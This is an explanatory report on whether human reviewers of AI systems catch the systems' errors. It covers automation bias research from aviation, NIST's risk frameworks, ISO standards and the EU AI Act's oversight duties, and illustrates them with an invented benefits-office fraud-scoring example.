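# Human review of AI systems: overreliance, oversight and whether a person in the loop reduces errors

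## What human oversight is and how people misuse automated advice

Human oversight of an AI system is any arrangement in which a person monitors the system and can correct, override or stop it. Hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies rely on such arrangements because AI systems make mistakes, and someone who knows the case may catch a mistake before it does harm. Lawmakers and standards bodies often ask for this oversight, but they also worry that the person will go along with the machine. Psychologists were already studying this problem among pilots in the 1990s.

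Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to score claims for the risk of fraud. A caseworker sees the score next to the claimant's documents and decides whether to pay, refuse or investigate. An honest claim might get a high score because the system has matched the claimant to the wage record of another person with the same name. A caseworker who opens the record can spot the mismatch, but one who refuses the claim because of the score leaves the claimant without money for rent. A caseworker can also make the opposite mistake and pay a fraudulent claim despite its high score, because a dozen other high-scoring claims that month turned out to be honest.

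In both stories the caseworker is the reviewer, the person who checks an AI output or action, whatever their job title. Refusing the honest claim is overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong, or relying on it more than its accuracy warrants. Paying the fraudulent claim is underreliance, which means rejecting an output that is right, or relying on it less than its accuracy warrants.

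### Oversight as a control on risk

In safety work, a risk is a possible harm weighed by how likely it is and how bad it would be. A risk control is a measure meant to lower the likelihood or the severity. Before the benefits office appoints any reviewer, it can clean up the wage records, or test the system on old claims and avoid using it for the kinds of claim it handles badly. Some mistakes will still get through, and the risk they carry is called the residual risk. Human oversight is usually added to control this residual risk.

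Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to assign people, train them and give them a place in its structure. Those people monitor the system and intervene when they see a need. Their oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely or less severe. To show that its oversight is effective by this definition, a benefits office would need more than a rule that a caseworker must look at every claim. It would have to show that claimants come to less harm than they would have without the caseworker.

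Gaube and colleagues describe three forms of oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person has to recognise a bad output while the system appears to be working normally, and then decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, reliably enough that the person and system together do better than either would alone.

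Even to detect errors, a reviewer must have access to the relevant information, notice it and read it correctly. The reviewer also needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible in the time available. Our caseworker could fail at any of these points. The wage record may be in another database, the office may allow only four minutes a claim, or a departure from the score may need a supervisor's signature. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They add that reviewers can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own.

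### Who does the reviewing

A human in the loop must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. Examples are a caseworker who rules on every claim and a radiologist who signs each report an AI tool drafts. The reviewer is usually the front-line professional who would previously have done the whole job.

A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can intervene. The benefits office might let the system pay low-risk claims automatically while an operator monitors many payments at once on a screen and can halt any of them. Payments now go out unless the operator stops them, so an operator who looks away in effect approves every payment made in that time.

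Other people oversee the system as a whole. They set its goals and limits and review totals, such as how many claims it flagged last month and how many refusals were overturned on appeal. They may be managers, developers, auditors or compliance officers, and they usually don't see individual claims before the decision. They therefore can't help the claimant with the wrong wage record, but they can find problems that aren't visible in a single file, such as the system scoring people with two employers too high.

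Gaube and colleagues divide oversight slightly differently. Real-time oversight is the correction of single outputs, whether the person is in the loop or on it. Systemic oversight deals with aggregates, as when a designer notices that a model's performance has drifted over time and retrains it. Compliance oversight is the enforcement of regulations and contracts. In their example, a hospital uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist overrides a wrong finding for one patient, a clinical safety officer tracks the pattern of false positives and negatives, and a governance committee may restrict the tool to certain patient groups. One person can hold two roles, since a radiologist who uses the tool is also its real-time overseer. Dividing oversight between people also carries a risk. When the same researchers analysed a hiring system, they found that its two designated overseers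 might each leave the responsibility to the other.

### What the cockpit taught

Much of the vocabulary for reviewers' mistakes comes from aviation, where automation changed a skilled job early. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) traces this change. Early airmail pilots navigated by sight, often following railway tracks. Instruments and autopilots then took over one task after another. Modern airline pilots spend most of their time checking that the displayed readings agree with one another and with what the aircraft should be doing, and little time looking out or handling the controls.

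The displays are very accurate, which makes the remaining errors hard to see. Mosier recounts the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in another mode, in which the same setting, "–33", meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The autopilot followed the setting correctly. To catch the problem, the crew had to notice that one figure did not fit with the other information they had. The caseworker has to do something similar with the wage record.

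In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse and disuse of automation. Use is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off, which depends on trust, workload and risk and varies widely between people. Misuse is overreliance, which can involve failing to monitor the automation or making biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, which they often attribute to false alarms.

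The problem of false alarms depends largely on the base rate, which is how common the thing being looked for is. In an invented example, the benefits office receives 1,000 claims, 10 of them fraudulent. The system flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the honest claims. Because 5 per cent of the 990 honest claims is about 50, roughly five flags in six are false. A caseworker who learns this from experience will start dismissing flags, including the nine correct ones. Parasuraman and Riley observe that designers often settle the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases without considering the base rate.

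Their last category, "abuse", concerns designers and managers who automate functions without due regard for what this does to human performance. The operator's job then becomes a by-product, made up of whatever the machine does not do, a difficulty that Lisanne Bainbridge had set out in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. Abuse can in turn encourage misuse and disuse. The point is an important one for anyone tempted to blame the caseworker, since the organisation decided what the caseworker would see and how long there would be to look at it.

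### Automation bias under test

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated outputs and to discount contrary information or not look for it. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their collaborators popularised the term and distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong automated advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In the benefits office, refusing the honest claim is an error of commission, and approving a fraudulent claim because its score was low is an error of omission.

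In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty undergraduates did a simplified flying task on a desktop computer. Each used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and had to press buttons when the aircraft's symbol passed marked points on a map or when a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events over eight trials. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka set the aid to not announce six of the events and to give a wrong instruction on six more. The students knew that the aid could fail, and they could check it against the map and gauges on the same screen, which they knew were always accurate.

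Students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The students do not seem to have followed the aid because they overestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. Skitka considers two explanations for such errors. People may act on the prompt without looking any further, or they may see the contrary reading and give it less weight. These call for different remedies, because a clearer display of the evidence helps only people who would otherwise not have looked.

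Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran flight scenarios with professional pilots, rather than students, who were trained on modern, screen-based cockpits. The researchers tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said afterwards that they did feel accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. That finding came from a later analysis of the data, and it may only mean that careful pilots describe themselves as accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether they checked may therefore get answers that are honest but wrong.

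Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which is monitoring a system too little because it usually works. They found that complacency appears when a person has several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, as the joystick task did for Skitka's students. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and teams as well as individuals, and they concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. That conclusion may be too strong, and researchers have tried many remedies since. But because experts are affected too, an organization can't assume that appointing a senior reviewer will solve the problem.

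Researchers do not fully agree on how to use these terms. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey count both kinds of error as results of automation bias and treat bias and complacency as overlapping, with attention central to both. When judging a reviewer, the number of errors matters more than the label. The ideas were applied to cockpits before they were applied to AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that automation bias has led to harms ranging from false legal accusations to death.

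### Why distrust is not the remedy

Teaching people to distrust automated advice could make them less accurate. In Skitka's study, a student who ignored the aid altogether would have avoided its errors but done worse overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid was right and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed (both differences are calculated from the averages in the report).

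Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, note that operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too heavily. The sensible aim is therefore to match reliance to accuracy. The caseworker should follow the score on the kinds of claim where it is usually right, and look more closely where it is often wrong or where the file contradicts it. This is much harder than trusting or distrusting every score, because the caseworker needs some way to tell the system's good outputs from its bad ones in each case.

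Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Deciding whether to add a human reviewer to an AI system requires a different comparison, between the system alone and the system with a person checking it. The experiment did not test the aid alone, but its design implies that an aid carrying out its own instructions would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. The students who worked with it averaged 88.67. They correctly handled nearly six of the twelve events the aid got wrong, but made mistakes on about five of the 88 it got right. The net gain of 0.67 events is well within what chance could produce in a group of forty.

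That result comes from one simulator and one group of busy students, and reviewers in a hospital or a benefits office may do much better or much worse. In any of these settings, adding a reviewer reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the reviewer corrects more of the system's errors than they introduce by changing correct outputs.

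## How voluntary risk frameworks treat human-AI interaction

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, released a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in January 2023. A benefits office that follows it has to decide who oversees its fraud-scoring system, make sure those people are competent, and write down how they work. NIST lets the office decide how many of the system's errors those overseers should catch.

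### The 2023 framework

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* has an appendix on human-AI interaction, but the outcomes for organisations to aim for are in a part called the Core. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. Governing means setting policies and roles and building a culture of attention to risk. Mapping means working out where the system will operate and what harm it could do there. The organisation then measures those risks, and manages them by putting resources into the most important ones and responding when something goes wrong. Under each function, NIST lists numbered outcomes, such as having a certain policy in place. Organisations may choose among them, and NIST says they are not a checklist.

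Under GOVERN 3.2, an organisation should have policies that define and distinguish people's roles in oversight and in "human-AI configurations", NIST's term for the ways people and AI systems work together. The benefits office would have to specify whether the caseworker decides, using the score as advice, or confirms a decision the system has proposed, and who looks at the monthly totals. That could prevent the confusion over responsibility that Gaube and colleagues found in a hiring system. NIST lists this outcome under workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, so a manager looking for guidance on oversight may miss it.

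MAP 2.2 and MAP 3.4 deal with what the caseworker knows. Under MAP 2.2, the organisation documents the limits of the system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help whoever makes the decisions. Our office might note, for example, that the system often confuses the wage records of people who share a name. Under MAP 3.4, the organisation defines, assesses and documents how operators become proficient "with AI system performance and trustworthiness". Years in the job would not be good evidence of this proficiency, because a caseworker can know benefits law thoroughly without knowing where the score tends to go wrong.

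Under MAP 3.5, an organisation should define, assess and document its processes for human oversight in accordance with its own policies. NIST does not explain there what "assess" means. One office might check that every file carries a caseworker's signature, while another might test whether caseworkers notice wrong scores. Both could report that they had met MAP 3.5, though only the second would have learned anything about errors.

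Other parts of the Core support the second office's reading. Under MEASURE 1.2, an organisation regularly assesses how effective its existing controls are, including through reports of errors and of potential impacts on affected communities. NIST also says organisations should track metrics for human-AI configurations. If the office counts the caseworker as a control, it should check whether the caseworker's review works, which it can't tell from a signature.

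MANAGE 2.4 calls for an organisation to have mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and for the people responsible to understand that the job is theirs. Overriding one score leaves the system running on the next claim, so a caseworker who sees the same wage-matching error four times in a week may be unable to prevent a fifth. Someone must be able to switch the score off, and the office must be able to process claims without it in the meantime. Under MANAGE 2.1, the office should already have considered workable alternatives that don't use AI.

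NIST is revising the framework, but in July 2026 its website still showed the 2023 text of the Core, with a notice that an updated version was in progress.

### Over-reliance as a listed risk

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as AI 600-1, is a companion for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. Published in July 2024, it describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, from help with making weapons to the energy that models consume. The seventh, "Human-AI Configuration", covers arrangements or interactions that lead a person to inappropriately treat a system as human, avoid it needlessly, rely on it too much or become emotionally entangled with it.

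The fraud score is not generative AI, so AI 600-1 does not directly apply to it. But suppose the office buys an add-on that uses a language model to write a paragraph under each score explaining it. The caseworker now reads, in fluent prose, that the claimant appears to have an undeclared job at a warehouse. The add-on is generative AI, and each part of NIST's definition describes a way the caseworker might respond badly to its explanation.

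In section 2.7, NIST first describes underreliance. People bring expertise to their work but may not know in detail how an AI system operates, and experts may be unnecessarily averse to it, depriving themselves or others of its benefits. NIST also warns that, because generative AI is complex and increasingly reliable, people may come to over-rely on it over time or think, without good reason, that its content is better than content from other sources. It calls this an example of automation bias, which it defines as "excessive deference to automated systems". The idea that reliability leads to over-reliance fits what Parasuraman and Manzey found about complacency.

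NIST says less about the other two problems. It warns that emotional entanglement could harm people psychologically, which seems a greater concern for someone who confides in a chatbot than for someone processing claims. The definition includes anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to nonhuman things, but section 2.7 doesn't discuss it separately. It could still matter to our caseworker, who may trust the paragraph as much as one written by a colleague who had looked into the case.

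NIST's statement that automation bias can make other risks worse is more important for oversight. One such risk is confabulation, NIST's word for confidently presented false content, which many people call hallucination. A false statement causes harm when someone believes it and acts on it. In NIST's example, a confabulated summary of a patient's records leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. NIST adds that a model may also produce made-up reasoning or citations that appear to support its answer, which could mislead people further. In the benefits office, a score of 91 alone might have prompted the caseworker to check the wage record, but a paragraph that already describes the record may make checking it seem unnecessary.

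According to NIST, automation bias can also worsen harmful bias. A generative system may work less well for some groups or languages, and people may wrongly trust it to work equally well for all. For instance, if the language model misreads documents written in a claimant's second language, the caseworker could rely on an overall accuracy figure and trust the model on the claims that need more care.

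In a footnote to AI 600-1, NIST suggests that organisations could sort the twelve risks into three groups, an idea it takes partly from an international scientific report on advanced AI published by the UK government. Confabulation goes under technical risks, or malfunction, while Human-AI Configuration goes under "misuse by humans (or malicious use)", along with weapons information and abusive content. That category fits overreliance poorly. Parasuraman and Riley did call overreliance "misuse", but they meant nothing malicious by it, and a caseworker who has four minutes for each claim and believes a plausible paragraph intends no harm. NIST offers the grouping only as one possibility and acknowledges that some risks cut across it. Even so, an organisation that adopted it could end up looking for someone to blame when it should be examining the caseworker's screen and workload.

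### The actions NIST suggests

AI 600-1 also contains tables of suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. Many of those tagged Human-AI Configuration are about records and rules. For example, an organisation might record in its AI inventory who oversees each system, write policies on acceptable use, or give users a way to send feedback and seek recourse.

Other actions with the same tag relate more directly to how well reviewers perform. NIST suggests keeping tests of human proficiency separate from tests of what the AI can do. This is sound advice, because knowing that a language model explains 95 per cent of scores correctly doesn't show whether the office's caseworkers can spot the other 5 per cent. NIST also suggests testing user instructions on actual users, and involving practitioners in trials that include crises and ethically sensitive situations. It advises organisations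 to avoid drawing conclusions about a system from narrow or anecdotal assessments, to continually track the outcomes of people working with generative AI, and to monitor whether their risk controls are effective, for example through field tests.

The tag also covers the wellbeing of workers exposed to violent or sexually explicit material during model training, and the terms of contracts with suppliers. An organisation could therefore complete many of the tagged actions without asking whether its reviewers accept wrong answers.

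One action that bears directly on reviewers does not carry the tag. NIST suggests that organisations record when human operators override a generative system's decisions, but tags this only as information integrity. The stated purpose is to learn whether the overrides relate to content provenance, meaning where content came from and who has changed it. A log of overrides would be useful to the benefits office for other reasons, but it would be easy to misread because it leaves out the mistakes that caseworkers missed. The log might show 30 overrides in a month, 28 of them correct. If the system made 35 mistakes that month, the caseworkers caught most of them, but if it made 300, they missed more than nine in ten.

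AI 600-1 lists no actions under MAP 3.5, the outcome on human oversight, probably because NIST's working group concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure. NIST says it may add the missing outcomes later. For now, an organisation that wants guidance from AI 600-1 on assessing oversight has to assemble it from actions listed under other headings.

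### International standards

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish ISO/IEC standards. These are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but some contain requirements that an organisation must meet before it can claim to conform. One of these is ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023. Its European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), dates from March 2026. The standard specifies how an organisation of any size should set up, run and keep improving a management system for the AI it provides or uses. A related standard, ISO/IEC 23894, covers AI risk management.

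ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems. The German standards institute DIN listed it as open for public comment until 16 February 2026. European standards bodies have a separate draft, CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, whose third part contains both requirements and guidance on human oversight. They intend this draft mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

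### Monitoring people after deployment

Even a well-designed review process may change once the system is in daily use. Caseworkers get used to the score, new staff arrive who never processed claims without it, and the supplier updates the model. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) looked at how organisations keep track of such changes. The report, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It surveys problems and does not give organisations a procedure to follow.

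The researchers divide monitoring into six categories, one of which is human factors, the measurement of how people and the system interact. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the published papers, and the researchers identified a wider range of difficulties in this category than in the others. They think this could mean the subject is relatively underexplored. The comparison is only suggestive, because neither the workshop participants nor the reviewed papers were random samples.

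Participants wanted to know more about who uses a system and how their behaviour changes as they use it. They also thought organisations should make better use of telemetry, the data a system collects automatically about its own use. In the benefits office, telemetry could show how often caseworkers open the wage record before they refuse a claim. A fall from 80 to 30 per cent over a year would give the office an early warning that didn't depend on caseworkers' memories. The office still wouldn't know whether caseworkers who opened the record had read it properly.

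Participants expected users to ignore automatic surveys, or to answer only when they were unhappy. This is a particular problem for detecting overreliance, since a caseworker who has accepted a false explanation has no reason to complain about it. In their section on human factors, Rao and colleagues discuss chatbots that flatter their users and people who attribute human traits to chatbots, but they do not name automation bias or overreliance.

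The document also reports two practical objections to human review. Participants said that needing a human in the loop raises a system's cost, and people may be unable to keep up when they monitor a fast, complex system live. Some participants asked how human checking should fit with a second AI model that judges the output of the first. In its notice announcing the document, NIST (2026) lists the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question.

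To measure how often a reviewer is right, an organisation needs the correct answers, and Rao and colleagues cite research finding that these are often late, expensive or unavailable once a system is in use. For example, if a caseworker refuses an honest claim as suspicious and the claimant never appeals, the office's records will list the refusal as correct.

### An entry in a risk register

These texts treat human review both as a source of risk and as a way to control it. AI 600-1 includes people trusting the system too much among its twelve risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary of AI 600-1, reports that NIST also thinks generative AI may warrant additional human review. Both can be true, but together they make it harder to count review as a control. An office might assign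 a caseworker to catch the system's false explanations, but the caseworker is inclined to believe them, and by NIST's account that inclination makes false explanations more dangerous. The review may still be worth having, but the office can't assume that it resolves the risk.

A risk register is a document in which an organisation records each risk, what it is doing about it and who is responsible. The table gives an invented entry for the benefits office, which uses the score and its written explanation to triage claims (sort them into those it will pay, refuse or investigate).

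| Field | Entry | What NIST's texts contain |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The office refuses an honest claim because of a wrong high score, and the claimant cannot pay the rent. | NIST asks organisations to document how likely and how serious each impact is (MAP 5.1). |
| Cause | The system matches the claimant to another person's wage record. The caseworker has four minutes and believes the explanation. | NIST names confabulation and automation bias as risks, and suggests that plans for measuring risk cover users' cognitive biases. |
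| Control | Before refusing, the caseworker opens the wage record and compares the name, date of birth and address. The office allows time for this and lets the caseworker depart from the score without a supervisor's signature. | NIST asks for a defined, assessed and documented oversight process (MAP 3.5). The choice of checks and the time for them are up to the office. |
| Owner | The head of claims, who can also suspend the score. | NIST asks for clear roles (GOVERN 2.1 and 3.2), executive responsibility (GOVERN 2.3) and assigned responsibility for shutdown (MANAGE 2.4). |
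| Measurement | Investigators re-examine a random sample of high-scoring claims without seeing the score or the decision. The office counts the wrong scores that caseworkers put right and the right scores they spoiled. | NIST asks for regular assessment of whether controls work (MEASURE 1.2), without prescribing this measure or a pass mark. |

The framework is voluntary, so NIST requires none of this. It asks for something under every heading, but its requests become less specific further down the table. An office could fill in the first four rows from documents and meetings. I expect offices to leave the last row blank most often, because filling it in takes investigators' time and may produce an embarrassing number.

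The head of claims owns the control because it depends on things a caseworker cannot change, such as the time allowed for each claim and access to the wage database.

The sample has to include claims on which the caseworker agreed with the score, because that is where overreliance would appear. In the invented fraud example, about five flags in six were false, so a sample of 120 high-scoring claims would contain roughly 100 honest claims and 20 fraudulent ones. Suppose the caseworkers paid 60 of the honest claims and refused 40, and also paid 5 of the fraudulent ones. The review would then have prevented 60 wrongful refusals, but 5 fraudulent claims would have been paid and 40 people would still have lost money they were owed. Whether that is acceptable depends on the office's risk tolerance, which under MAP 1.5 it should have written down beforehand. If the result is unacceptable, the head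 of claims can change the review, give caseworkers more time or suspend the score.

The 40 wrongful refusals are the residual risk. Under MANAGE 1.4, organisations document the residual risks to those who acquire an AI system and to its end users. Here those are the office and the caseworker, so MANAGE 1.4 leaves out the claimant who can't pay the rent. Other outcomes in the Core cover effects on individuals and communities, so an office that reads all of it should not overlook the claimant. It would still be safer to include the 40 wrongful refusals in the MANAGE 1.4 entry.

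## What the law requires of the people who oversee AI

Some of what NIST recommends will become compulsory in the European Union. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, and EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions. British and American rules also rely on human review. None of these rules sets the share of a system's errors that a reviewer must catch.

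The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. If a software company sells the fraud score to our benefits office, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, so the fraud score would probably be high-risk.

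### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026 and marks no passage as amended. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including through suitable interface tools. For the fraud score, that could mean showing the claimant's date of birth next to the one on the wage record, because a score of 91 alone gives a caseworker very little basis for judging the claim.

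Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The paragraph also covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a company that sells a score meant to prompt an investigation can probably foresee that a busy office will treat it as a reason to refuse.

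Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider might disable the "refuse" button until the caseworker has opened the wage record, or instruct the office to have a second caseworker check every refusal.

Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output in any particular case, and to stop the system safely. The provider must help them stay alert to automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

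A caseworker could have all of these abilities and still refuse the honest claim. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but the Act sets no accuracy requirement for the people who oversee them. A regulator's best argument would rest on the word "effectively" in Article 14(1), since oversight that rarely changes a wrong output is hard to call effective.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person independently let through 30 per cent of false matches, the pair would let through 9 per cent. They would do worse if both found the same lookalike convincing, or if the second relied on the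 first. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams too.

The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### What the deployer has to do

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". In the benefits office, competence would include knowing that the system confuses people who share a name. A caseworker who needs a supervisor's signature to depart from a score lacks some of the authority, and one with four minutes for each claim arguably lacks the support. But the article does not define these terms, and Article 26(3) leaves the office free to decide how to organise its staff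 to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers of high-risk AI to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use.

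Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short for someone who discovers a mistake late. If a claimant challenges a refusal after eight months, the office may already have deleted any record of how long the caseworker had the file open.

A public body such as our office has a further duty under Article 27, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the July 2026 text. Before first using the system, the office must assess the likely impact on fundamental rights and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The assessment must describe how the office will implement human oversight, but it doesn't have to show that caseworkers can catch a wrong score.

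### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The Omnibus left the underlying obligations unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

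The European Commission has not finished explaining those obligations either. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) deal only with whether a system is high-risk. The Commission intends to issue separate guidelines on the requirements for such systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. According to a commentary in the newsletter p4sc4l, the draft rejects the idea that a system stops being high-risk because a person is involved. If that reading is right, the benefits office could not avoid Article 14 by describing the score as mere advice to caseworkers.

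Providers are also waiting for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN/CENELEC's draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out in August 2026, with public comments due by 7 October. The draft covers every sector, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, so its wording has to suit both radiologists and caseworkers.

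*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* describes a trade-off for any such standard. Checklists are simple to apply but may miss ineffective oversight, while testing overseers in the many settings where they work takes a lot of resources. In the benefits office, an inspector with a checklist could confirm in an afternoon that the score has an off switch. Finding out whether caseworkers notice false scores would take prepared cases, staff time and someone who knows the right answers.

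### The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names. The Act leaves out algorithm aversion, for example, which is people's tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

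The Act gives providers no guidance on how to make overseers aware of their bias. A provider might therefore add a sentence about it to the user manual and do nothing more. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and an awareness measure therefore has to work.

Even a measure that raised awareness might not prevent many errors. Skitka's students often followed their aid's wrong instructions although they knew it could fail. They may not have known about their own tendency to follow it, which is the subject of Article 14. But Parasuraman and Manzey doubted that instructions could prevent the bias at all. While the Act was being prepared, the European Parliament called for safety by design and appropriate training to overcome automation bias. It also warned that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective. Laux and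 Ruschemeier point out that this warning is missing from the final recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles.

A warning could also make overseers too distrustful of the system. Since the Act mentions only excessive reliance, a provider might try to comply by designing the system so that overseers reject its output too readily. The provider would not bear the consequences of the resulting mistakes. Caseworkers might investigate honest claimants despite correct low scores, or approve fraudulent claims despite correct high scores.

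Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the division of duties between provider and deployer doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but research also links the bias to tiredness, workload, training and accountability, which depend largely on the deployer. For example, our caseworkers have four minutes for each claim, and the provider can't give them more time.

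Article 26(2) requires competence, training and support but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read it together with Article 14, so that deployers as well as providers must enable awareness of the bias, to the extent that they control its causes. They also object to limiting the remedy to awareness. A deployer could lighten the workload, which may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, but the wording of Article 14(4)(b) does not require this.

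A regulator would struggle to prove a breach. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong refusal rarely proves automation bias, because the caseworker may have misread the record. Psychologists usually detect the bias in experiments with many decisions. Re-enacting an office's decisions for a court would probably be too slow and expensive, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect the parties to rely on expert witnesses. An expert could examine the training materials and the time stamps on decisions. If caseworkers spent nine seconds on each refusal, the expert would have good reason to doubt that they had read the wage record.

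Proof also requires a right answer to compare with the decision, and people sometimes disagree about what that is. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring. The provider's test of fairness requires the selection rate for any minority group to be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which fails the test, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer might judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's figure.

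Where the right answers are known, an office could test how scores affect its caseworkers' decisions. For example, it could give one group 100 honest claims with falsely high scores, and a comparable group the same claims without scores. If the first group refused 40 and the second refused 10, the scores would account for about 30 of the refusals. The office could then change the screen or the time limit and repeat the test. The results would be far more useful to a regulator than evidence about what caseworkers were thinking.

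Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that empirical testing of this kind could be the "gold standard", though they expect little support for requiring it for every high-risk system. They propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with it. A standard might instead include a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists.

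They also point to a gap in the law's coverage. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that the provider itself judges to pose no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. But a tool meant only to support a person can still sway that person, and Article 14 doesn't apply to exempt systems. Systems that profile individuals don't qualify for the exemption, so the provider of our fraud score probably couldn't use it.

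### When a score is itself the decision

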